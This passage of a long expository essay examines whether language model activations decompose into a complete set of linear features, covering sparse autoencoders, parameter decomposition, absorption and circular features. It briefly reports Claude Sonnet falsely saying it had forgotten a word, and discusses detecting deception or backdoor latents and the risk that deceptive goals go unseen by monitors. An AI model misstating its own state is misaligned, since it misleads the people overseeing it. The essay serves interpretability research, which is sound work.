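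The evidence is weakest on completeness. The dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi, who used SAEs on OthelloGPT and found only 9 of 180 board-state features.

Sonnet dates from March 2024 and is now several generations old. Later work has mostly added more features and more models. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists 2025 papers that found directions for truthfulness in LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, for political leaning in three smaller models, and for refusal, sycophancy and hallucination in two others. Garg and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Lindsey and colleagues use linear features to explain how language models write poems and answer simple questions.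 The capacity theorem by Garg and colleagues is the main theoretical advance of 2026, but neither it nor these empirical results show that a dictionary can be complete.

### A list of every feature

Supporters care about completeness because of AI safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought a list of all its features would be a powerful tool, because researchers could make claims about every feature and might discover dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Listing the neurons would be enough in a network without superposition, but with superposition researchers need the atoms, which would let them unfold the activations into those of a larger network with one neuron per feature.

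Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and backdoors in code. In one case, they asked Sonnet to forget a word, which its architecture makes impossible, and it replied that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When they held that latent at twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and wrote that it couldn't forget it. The researchers caution that such latents may have innocent uses and that their work doesn't show that any feature is useful for safety.

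Using a latent in this way to detect something dangerous requires only the weak hypothesis, but concluding that a model contains nothing dangerous requires the strong one. It also requires a complete list of features. The Sonnet dictionary covered only about three in five London boroughs, and a list with the same coverage of dangerous features would miss about two in five. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features with their methods would take far more computing power than it took to train the model.

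### From many features to all features

Finding many linear features can't show that all of a model's features are linear. Suppose researchers picked 100 features at random and found that every one was linear. If 3% of the model's features were nonlinear, they would still get this result about one time in 20, so they couldn't confidently rule that possibility out. In a model with 12 million features, roughly the number of latents that were ever active in the largest Sonnet dictionary, 3% would be 360,000 features.

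The features studied so far aren't a random sample either. Researchers tend to choose features that are common and easy to name, and an SAE can return only directions, whatever the activations contain. Merullo and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found linear representations of relations whose members often appear together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not of rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. The models may have known the rarer facts less well, but the result is still a reason to be careful about generalising from common features to rare ones.

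A better argument for "all" relies on a shared cause. If linear storage is more efficient for every feature, training should favour it for every feature, including those nobody has examined. Only the efficiency premise supports a claim this general. Sparsity and capacity make a complete linear code possible, while the probes and steering experiments establish particular cases and so support only the weak hypothesis. But linear storage also uses up dimensions, so the efficiency argument makes linear features a sensible default without ruling out exceptions.

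None of these researchers defends the strong hypothesis outright. Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that linear features are "widespread". Bricken and colleagues came closest to claiming completeness when they conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some idealised set of features, but they took no position on whether models are really composed of features. Templeton and colleagues were fairly convinced that the theory was useful, but thought it had not been tested much.

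Chris Olah, who worked on all three papers, gave up the claim that features are one-dimensional. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he wrote that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that it would be "back to the drawing board" if features didn't add together and scale with intensity.

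## The case for stopping at the weak hypothesis

The efficiency argument describes how a network would best store a property, but assumes that the network has to store it. Smith's essay questions that assumption, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983). Dennett criticised a similar assumption in cognitive science, that a system can know something only if some part of the system represents it, as a cell in a spreadsheet represents a price.

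### Tacit knowledge

A representation like the spreadsheet's is explicit, as an atom with a single meaning would be. Knowledge is tacit if it lies in what a system reliably does and no part of the system represents it. Dennett once heard a chess programmer complain that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program's code corresponded to it.

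Smith uses the example of how a knight moves in chess. A network could look up a stored rule and apply it, or it could have a collection of circuits that produce the right moves without any feature for the rule. Suppose one layer has 64 atoms for the square a knight stands on, and the next has 64 atoms for the squares it can reach. The weight between two atoms is 1 if a knight can jump from the first square to the second, and 0 otherwise. 336 of the weights are 1, and together the weights give the correct moves from every square on an empty board. A complete list of the 128 atoms would contain only squares, so it would leave out the rule for how knights move.

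However, this small network satisfies the strong hypothesis. One atom is active in the first layer, two to eight are active in the second, and the computation is a simple operation on their values. So tacit knowledge doesn't by itself refute the strong hypothesis. It does undermine the inference from a complete list of a model's features to a complete list of what the model knows or will do, and the plan to make models safe by listing their features depends on that inference.

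Smith's other chess example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself the game. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a tree search that explores how the game might continue after each move. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep found better positions after A. Some variable has to record the choice, but the reasons for it are spread over the whole search, and there may be no single place where we could read them.

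The best reply is that a tacit process can still pass linearly represented values from one step to the next. Smith accepts that we could read some judgments about a position directly from AlphaZero's network. OthelloGPT similarly stores the board as directions, whether or not it has an atom for any rule of Othello. AlphaZero's search is ordinary software that runs outside its neural network, so it shows that an AI system can have tacit knowledge but gives little evidence about activations. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights.

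Smith worries that goals and deception might also be tacit. A bacterium behaves as if it had the goal of reproducing, because many separate behaviours together lead it to reproduce, but it doesn't represent that goal anywhere. If a model pursued a harmful goal in this way, searching its activations for a "goal" atom would find nothing.

### The regress argument

Dennett also argued that some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a chess player could work out a knight's move only by consulting a mental picture of the board. They would then have to work out how the knight moves on that mental board, which is almost the same problem. If that required another picture, the problem would repeat without end. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so some step has to produce the right result without consulting anything.

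This shows that tacit knowledge exists, but not how much of it there is. A supporter of the strong hypothesis can say that all of it is in the weights connecting one set of atoms to the next, as in the knight example.

The regress is a bigger problem for monosemanticity, or at least for the idea that a feature with a clear meaning explains what a model understands. If we say that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we still have to explain how that feature recognises Arabic. Smith points out that it might respond only to the letters of the alphabet, or also to grammar. Both versions could have the same label, but the second would be much harder to explain.

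### Circuits before features

Interpretability researchers usually look for features first and then ask how they connect into circuits. Smith suggests that this may be the wrong order. Circuits may be the basic objects, features may sometimes be a by-product of them that appears in the activations, and some computations might not produce features at all.

Probes and SAEs can't show how often that happens, because they detect only directions. To find computations that produce no directions, researchers would need a way to identify mechanisms without first identifying features.

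Supporters can also argue that the strong hypothesis is worth testing even if it is probably false, because it makes predictions that can fail, unlike the weak hypothesis or the claim that some knowledge is tacit. In the discussion after the essay, Smith agreed, and said that a structure that has a clear role in the network's algorithm but doesn't fit the feature model would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. But Smith also warned that people can protect the hypothesis from such evidence by making their definition of "feature" vaguer.

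In a later review, Smith wrote that the essay should have been written more confidently and that its title should have said the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. Smith now thought the regress had probably always ruled out versions that include monosemanticity. Smith was also sceptical of a version in which atoms are the network's main internal format, whatever they mean, but found it more defensible. The review cites no new experiment, so Smith's added confidence applies mainly to monosemanticity. Smith also noted that people still find SAEs valuable for exploring and debugging models, and considered this a better use for them than searching for a model's true variables. Smith left open whether SAEs are worth what they cost to develop.

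### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find mechanisms directly, by dividing up a network's weights instead of its activations. The weights are a long list of numbers, so we can treat them as one vector θ and write it as a sum of vectors of the same length:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread over many neurons and several layers, but a single component $P_c$ could contain all of them. Removing that component should change the output on inputs that require the fact and on no others.

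They look for components that add up to the original weights, that are as simple as possible, and of which as few as possible are needed on any one input. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, repeats three steps:

1. Run the original network on some inputs, and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output.
2. Add up only the components with the highest estimates, and run the network again with this sum as its weights.
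3. Adjust the components so that the second output matches the first, all the components together add up to θ, and each one involves few layers and few directions.

Braun and colleagues propose defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. We would then need to know the mechanisms before we could list the features, which puts circuits before features, as Smith suggested.

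The toy network that stores five features in two dimensions has a weight matrix with five columns, one for each feature's direction. In a test on this network, the method found five components that each matched one column. The average cosine similarity between components and columns was 0.998 (1 means the same direction), although the components were about 11% too short. So splitting the weights recovered the features' directions almost exactly in a network built to fit the additive model.

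The method used too much memory for anything but toy networks. Each component was as large as the network, so a thousand components needed a thousand times the memory. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many components an input would need, and the decomposition was poor if they guessed wrong.

### Random and worst-case removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces much smaller. They write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

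$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent measures the activation along one direction, $V_c$, and writes the result along another, $U_c$. The method still uses directions, but it doesn't assume that activations are sparse sums of them. A mechanism that needs several dimensions can consist of several subcomponents.

A small added network predicts how important each subcomponent is for the current input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

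$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ stays fully on, and one with $g_c = 0$ can end up at any strength. The output has to stay the same anyway, and a penalty pushes the importance values towards zero. A subcomponent therefore counts as unimportant only if its strength makes no difference.

This rules out many artificial decompositions. Suppose a layer passes on a two-dimensional activation unchanged. Two pieces are enough, one for each axis. We could instead use four pieces, for directions 45 degrees apart, and mark only one as important at a time. Each would correctly pass on an activation along its own direction, but with all four on, the output would be twice as long as it should be. If we halved the pieces so that they added up to the right weights, each one alone would give only half the output. An SAE has no such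 constraint, so a large one could memorise its training data.

When the researchers added a layer like this to the toy network, the method found exactly two subcomponents for it, although it could have used up to 20. It still recovered the directions of the five features almost perfectly and did not underestimate their lengths. On another toy task, with 50 neurons, its result conflicted with part of the earlier method's result. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the approach to small transformers and recovered the circuit that one of them used to continue repeated sequences.

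In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose a complete language model. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and split its 24 internal weight matrices into subcomponents. In addition to random strengths, they used an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of strengths. They also penalized subcomponents that are important too often, since one that does two unrelated jobs will be important more often than one that does a single job.

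About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. Some have simple roles, such as responding to the word "it". Others are hardly sparse. In one pair that directs attention to recent tokens, one subcomponent is important on 97% of tokens and the other on nearly 100%. The pair works across several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, used more latents whenever more were available.

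### Editing a mechanism

If subcomponents are real mechanisms, editing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that was active on the first character of emoticons and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers also call their example cherry-picked.

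Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) ran a more convincing test in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their version of the method decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one large remainder. They chose two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". In a 12-layer model, they found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one of the two lines. They then swapped the output directions within two pairs of these. The model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

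Training had not prepared the subcomponents for this swap, and the researchers tried it only on those two pairs, so they didn't select the result from many attempts. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by the evidence behind them, and the highest grades require an intervention with a measured effect on behaviour, which this experiment provides. But the model had memorised two short phrases, which makes this an easy case, and editing general knowledge would probably be much harder.

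### Limits of parameter decomposition

Decomposing the weights doesn't solve the problem of completeness. The table shows how well the 67-million-parameter model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss (lower is better) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
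| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last three rows differ, so the "unimportant" subcomponents do make a difference. The final figure is close to the 10% for GPT-4 with an SAE at one layer, although here the researchers replaced the weights in every layer of a far smaller model.

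The worst-case test is harder still. After an adversary had searched for a damaging combination for 20 steps, the model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83, and after 320 steps they diverged by 40. Worst-case failures matter because researchers want to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 subcomponents that could predict a closing angle bracket when everything else was off, but they failed completely when the adversary could switch other subcomponents back on. A circuit chosen to withstand the adversary needed 162 subcomponents for a nearly identical prediction.

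Decompositions of the same model can also differ between training runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that for two decompositions of one model from different random starts, the best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. The number of subcomponents may be stable even though their identities are not. Their own targeted decompositions matched each other much more closely, but could miss a mechanism if another one did the same job.

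The approach itself assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and it doesn't yet explain how those mechanisms combine. Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams show which subcomponents influence which others, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. A rule like the knight's move could appear as a group of subcomponents, but the reasons behind a choice like AlphaZero's depend on interactions among many steps. A list of subcomponents could leave out those reasons, just as a list of features could.

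The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models people care about. As of July 2026, the largest model anyone had fully decomposed was still the 67-million-parameter model. GPT-2-XL, the 2019 model in the wedding experiment, is more than twenty times larger.

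## Does a sparse dictionary converge on one complete set of features?

If the strong hypothesis is true and SAE training works well, dictionaries trained on the same activations should contain the same atoms, and large dictionaries should leave out only noise. Neither has happened so far. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The SAEs they studied were neither complete nor atomic, and other groups have found that SAEs aren't unique either.

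These failures could mean that the network has no canonical set of atoms, or that it has one the training method can't find. Artificial data helps tell these apart, because the researcher chooses the features and so knows the right answer. If an SAE fails on such data in the same way as on a language model, the failure isn't evidence that the language model lacks atoms.

### Splitting and combining

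When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a latent often splits into several narrower ones. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate latents for words that start with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l".

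Splitting can be harmful because it doesn't have to follow distinctions that the network makes. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data with only two features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two. Dictionaries that are too small instead merge features that tend to occur together, because one shared latent reduces the error more than a latent for only one of them.

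Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries contain new information or mostly redescribe what smaller ones contain. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction error fell, the latent had added something that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the latent overlapped with what the smaller dictionary already reconstructed. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually reduced the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new in this sense, including one for the phrase "make sure".

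New latents show that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, as we would expect if the network has more than 768 features. The other latents are a bigger problem for the idea of one complete set, because some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's atoms at once, as if the larger dictionary had combined simple features into compound ones.

The earlier example of coloured shapes, which Leask and colleagues credit to Smith, shows why this happens. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents can match the network's six atoms exactly, but a dictionary of nine can give each combination its own latent and incur a smaller sparsity penalty. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower training loss but describes the network less well. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the network would have 200 atoms and the dictionary could have 10,000 latents.

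Replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents doesn't solve this. If the limit is one, the six-part dictionary can reconstruct only the colour or the shape, leaving half of the squared length unexplained, while the nine-part dictionary reconstructs both. If the limit is two, both dictionaries give perfect reconstructions, so they have the same loss.

The activations don't fully determine the six parts either. Every input in the example has exactly one colour and one shape, so we could add any vector to all three colour atoms and subtract it from all three shape atoms without changing any activation. Inputs with a colour but no shape would remove this freedom. How much of a network's vocabulary we can recover therefore depends partly on which combinations occur in the data.

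To look for atoms that combine simpler ones in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the atoms of the first. It represented each of the 49,152 atoms as a combination of about four from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. The atom for Albert Einstein was a mixture that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E". Given only the descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time.

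This evidence is suggestive, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. Shi and colleagues also point out that it was tested only on the dictionary's weights, not on activations or with interventions. A network might have a real atom for Einstein whose direction partly aligns with the one for "scientist" because the two occur together, and splitting that atom would be a mistake.

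### Absorption

A latent with a clear meaning can also fail to activate on some inputs that fit it. Chanin and colleagues found an example while studying how Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, identifies the first letter of a word. One SAE latent was active on most words that start with "S", but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but the latent was so strongly active that it supplied about as much of that direction as the usual latent does on other words.

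Chanin and colleagues found that removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When they first took the "starts with S" direction out of the latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The first-letter information was therefore in the activation and the model used it, but the dictionary had stored it under "short". They call this feature absorption.

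Absorption also comes from the sparsity penalty. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and both of length 1. Since "short" always starts with "S", its activation is $w_1 + w_2$. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w_1 - \delta w_2)\cdot h\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot h)$$

with atoms $w_1$ and $w_2 + \delta w_1$. The number δ runs from 0, for no absorption, to 1, for full absorption. On "short", the latents are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

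$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

This is exact for every δ. The average penalty is

$$p_S + p_{\text{short}}\,(1-\delta)$$

where $p_S$ is the share of inputs that start with "S" and $p_{\text{short}}$ the share that are "short". More absorption always means a lower penalty. At δ = 1, the first latent is silent on "short" and works normally on every other "S" word. If atoms must have length 1, the absorbing latent has to be 1.41 instead of 1, but that is still less than the 2 it costs to keep the features apart.

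Chanin and colleagues then trained an SAE on artificial data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed one of the pair into the other and still recovered the two independent features. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the dependent feature occurred alone 5% of the time.

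This data fit the additive model exactly, with sparse features and no superposition, yet a dictionary of the right size still learned the wrong features. Absorption is therefore a fault of the training method and would occur even if the strong hypothesis were true. It is also likely to be common, because many features form hierarchies, such as poodle, dog and animal.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They calculated the absorption rate by dividing the number of absorbed words by the number whose first letter a linear probe gets right. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rates reached about 35% and were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues think the measure undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The measure also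 depends on thresholds they set by hand and covers only first letters.

Absorption matters for anyone who wants to use latents to detect unwanted behavior. A latent for deception could look reliable on every example a researcher inspects, yet fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent.

### Different seeds, different atoms

Even at a fixed size, what an SAE learns depends on the seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair of latents as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues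 (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one of them had a close match in the others.

| Study | Model | Type of SAE | Latents | Share that recurs with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | ReLU with penalty | 3,072 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Top-k | 16,384 | 75% |
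| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Top-k | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Top-k | 131,000 | 30% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the models, layers and matching rules differ. But Paulo and Belrose also varied dictionary size alone, and larger dictionaries agreed less with each other. If dictionaries were converging on a fixed list, we would expect larger ones to agree more. Longer training increased agreement. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so any single dictionary probably misses features that another run would have found.

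Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training loss, which has many local minima (solutions that no small change can improve). Different starting points lead to different minima.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent recurs across runs. About 52% appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% appeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, although the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower activity. With ten times the usual training data, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

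These results are less damaging to the strong hypothesis than the table suggests, because the latents that contribute most are fairly reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, so the runs may represent the same information along different axes. However, this region has about 60% of the effective dimension of the whole space, and regions that large would overlap a good deal anyway.

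Artificial data again shows how this could happen. The researchers created 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and the other 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs found the first group almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. All 100 features were equally real, so here too the instability is not evidence against their existence. It does suggest that some features may be impossible to identify from activations alone.

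Stability also depends heavily on the choice of SAE. With the older ReLU design, which penalises the sum of the latents, only 0.3% of latents were unstable and 81% were stable. But these dictionaries explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for top-k dictionaries of similar sparsity. Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that the atoms are right, because the same penalty favours absorption in every run, so every run may absorb the same features.

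Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was much more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much of the variance. At least some of the disagreement between seeds is therefore avoidable, and a better training method might remove more of it.

### The error in larger dictionaries

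Reconstruction error falls more slowly as dictionaries grow. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced the squared error by 18%, but doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 reduced the error by only 6%. Part of this slowdown may come from training, since the largest dictionary was trained on the same amount of data as the smallest.

Gao and colleagues found that a falling curve plus a constant fitted their results best, which implies that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. They suggested that activations might contain an unstructured part, similar to random noise, that no sparse dictionary can describe efficiently. To check this, they trained SAEs on random noise. Judging by the exponents that Shi and colleagues report, doubling the dictionary reduced the error on noise by about 3%, and reduced the error above the constant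 on GPT-2's activations by about 16%. Dictionaries therefore capture mostly structure in real activations, but enlarging them would hardly reduce the error from a noise-like part.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar curve for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, using public SAEs with about 60 active latents each. For a dictionary with $d$ latents, the share of the variance left unexplained was roughly

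$$0.186 + 2.708\, d^{-0.317}$$

| Latents | Unexplained variance according to the fit |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 19% |

If this curve holds, going from a million latents to a billion would gain only three percentage points. But the 18.6% limit is an extrapolation, and it applies to dictionaries with about 60 active latents, so it doesn't rule out a complete dictionary with several hundred active at a time.

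### Rare features

The remaining error is called "dark matter", after a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's July 2024 research updates. Olah's explanation is that most features are too rare for SAEs to find. A dictionary of 13 million features for Claude included some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion.

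On this account, the strong hypothesis could be true even if a complete dictionary is out of reach. If a particular coffee shop is mentioned once in a billion tokens, the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used would include it about eight times. Olah thought finding features below some frequency might be effectively impossible without much more efficient methods.

The estimate assumes that everything Claude has learned about has its own atom. But a network could represent a particular coffee shop by activating "coffee shop", "San Francisco" and a few atoms for its name, and store the facts about it in the weights that respond to this combination. In that case, we could infer little about how many atoms a model has from how many things it has learned about. The network in the coloured shapes example similarly recognises nine kinds of object with six atoms.

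### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues studied the error directly. They took about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, ran them through existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and recorded each reconstruction error $e(h)$. They then fitted the linear map $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation, which splits the error in two:

$$e(h) = \underbrace{B h}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\big(e(h) - B h\big)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

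A linear map can pick out missing features if their directions are nearly perpendicular to those of the features the SAE has found. It can't easily predict the SAE's own mistakes, such as activating the wrong latent, because the encoder is nonlinear. "Nonlinear error" therefore doesn't mean the network has nonlinear features.

On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and it explained less for larger dictionaries. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, and nearly all of the reduction in total error came from the linear part. This partly fits Olah's account, because larger dictionaries do seem to capture features that smaller ones missed. But it also suggests that a substantial part of the error has another cause.

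Engels and colleagues then took a dictionary whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents were slightly easier to interpret. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Restoring either part of the error improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part also affects those predictions.

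To interpret the two parts, the researchers assumed that the error has three sources: features that the SAE hasn't learned, a dense component of the activation that has no sparse description, and errors that the SAE introduces itself. They tested this using an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, so that they knew every atom. When they added noise to the reconstruction to imitate the SAE's own errors, their estimate from the nonlinear part had a correlation of 0.90 with that noise. When they added noise to the input to imitate a dense component, the correlation was only 0.14.

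If real activations behave in the same way, most of the nonlinear error comes from the SAE and is evidence against the training method rather than the strong hypothesis. But they may not, because the first test used data that came from an SAE, which is close to assuming that activations are sparse sums. In a second test, with sums of random directions, the method gave misleading results even without added noise. A more powerful encoder left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so if the SAE is responsible, its atoms probably contribute to the error too.

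The dense component is the more serious problem for the strong hypothesis. The fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain however large the dictionary became. Unlearned features can't explain this remainder, because an unlimited dictionary would have learned them. If the remainder is real and later layers use it, that part of the activation isn't sparse, though it could still be linear.

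Engels and colleagues report one result in the hypothesis's favour, that a linear probe can predict an activation's squared length almost perfectly. We would expect this if activations were sums of nearly perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length would then be the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features, and the probe $\sum_i s_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the unit direction of feature $i$, would give the same number. This is a weak test, since activations dominated by a single direction could pass it too.

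### When the features are known

The most direct way to test SAEs is to train them on data that satisfies the strong hypothesis and count how many features they recover. Shi and colleagues describe such an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who placed 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with the same number of latents. Two popular kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a top-k SAE found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as they presumably are in language, the SAEs found between 7% and 43% of the features, depending on the design. Those found by the two popular kinds were nearly all among the most common.

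So a dictionary's failure to find a complete set of atoms is weak evidence that none exists. Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right atoms, since an SAE can explain two thirds of the variance while recovering almost none of them. Much of the empirical case for the strong hypothesis depends on dictionaries whose atoms nobody can compare with the right ones.

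Board games allow a partial check on trained networks. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves, and tested how well individual latents identified facts about the board, such as which piece stands on a given square. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. Nearly all of these facts could therefore be read from the activations along a single direction, but the dictionaries had no good latent for many of them.

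## Are features single directions, or circles and curves?

An SAE can only return single directions, so whatever it finds will look one-dimensional. Before asking whether some features need more than one dimension, we have to define what that means. Latitude and longitude together make a two-dimensional feature, "location", but we lose nothing by treating them as two separate features.

### Irreducible features

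Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a definition. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in either of these ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of place names are an example.
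- The feature is a mixture of parts that never occur together. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own axis.

A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no choice of axes makes its coordinates independent and no straight line contains a large share of its points. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. For any choice of axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no straight line contains more than two of the points.

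Real activations are messier, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the mutual information between the two axes, measured at the rotation that makes it smallest. The second is the largest share of the points that fits in a thin band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high first score and a low second one.

They used SAEs to search for candidates. An SAE trained on a circle covers it with many latents, as Michaud's experiments showed, and neighbouring latents point in similar directions. So they grouped a dictionary's atoms by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting point clouds. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for days of the week ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th. In each, the points lay around a circle in calendar order. The same search found circles for days and months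 in Mistral 7B, and Llama 3 8B's activations on calendar questions also formed circles.

Seven isolated points, one for each day of the week, are a borderline case of a circular feature. Any two of them lie on a line, so under the strict definition the seven count as a mixture. The evidence for a circle is stronger if the model also uses the space between the points. Anthropic's Chris Olah suggested checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues tried something similar in Mistral 7B and found that "very early" on a given day lay towards the previous day, and "very late" towards the next.

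### Two descriptions of the weekday circle

Suppose the days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday:

| Day | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
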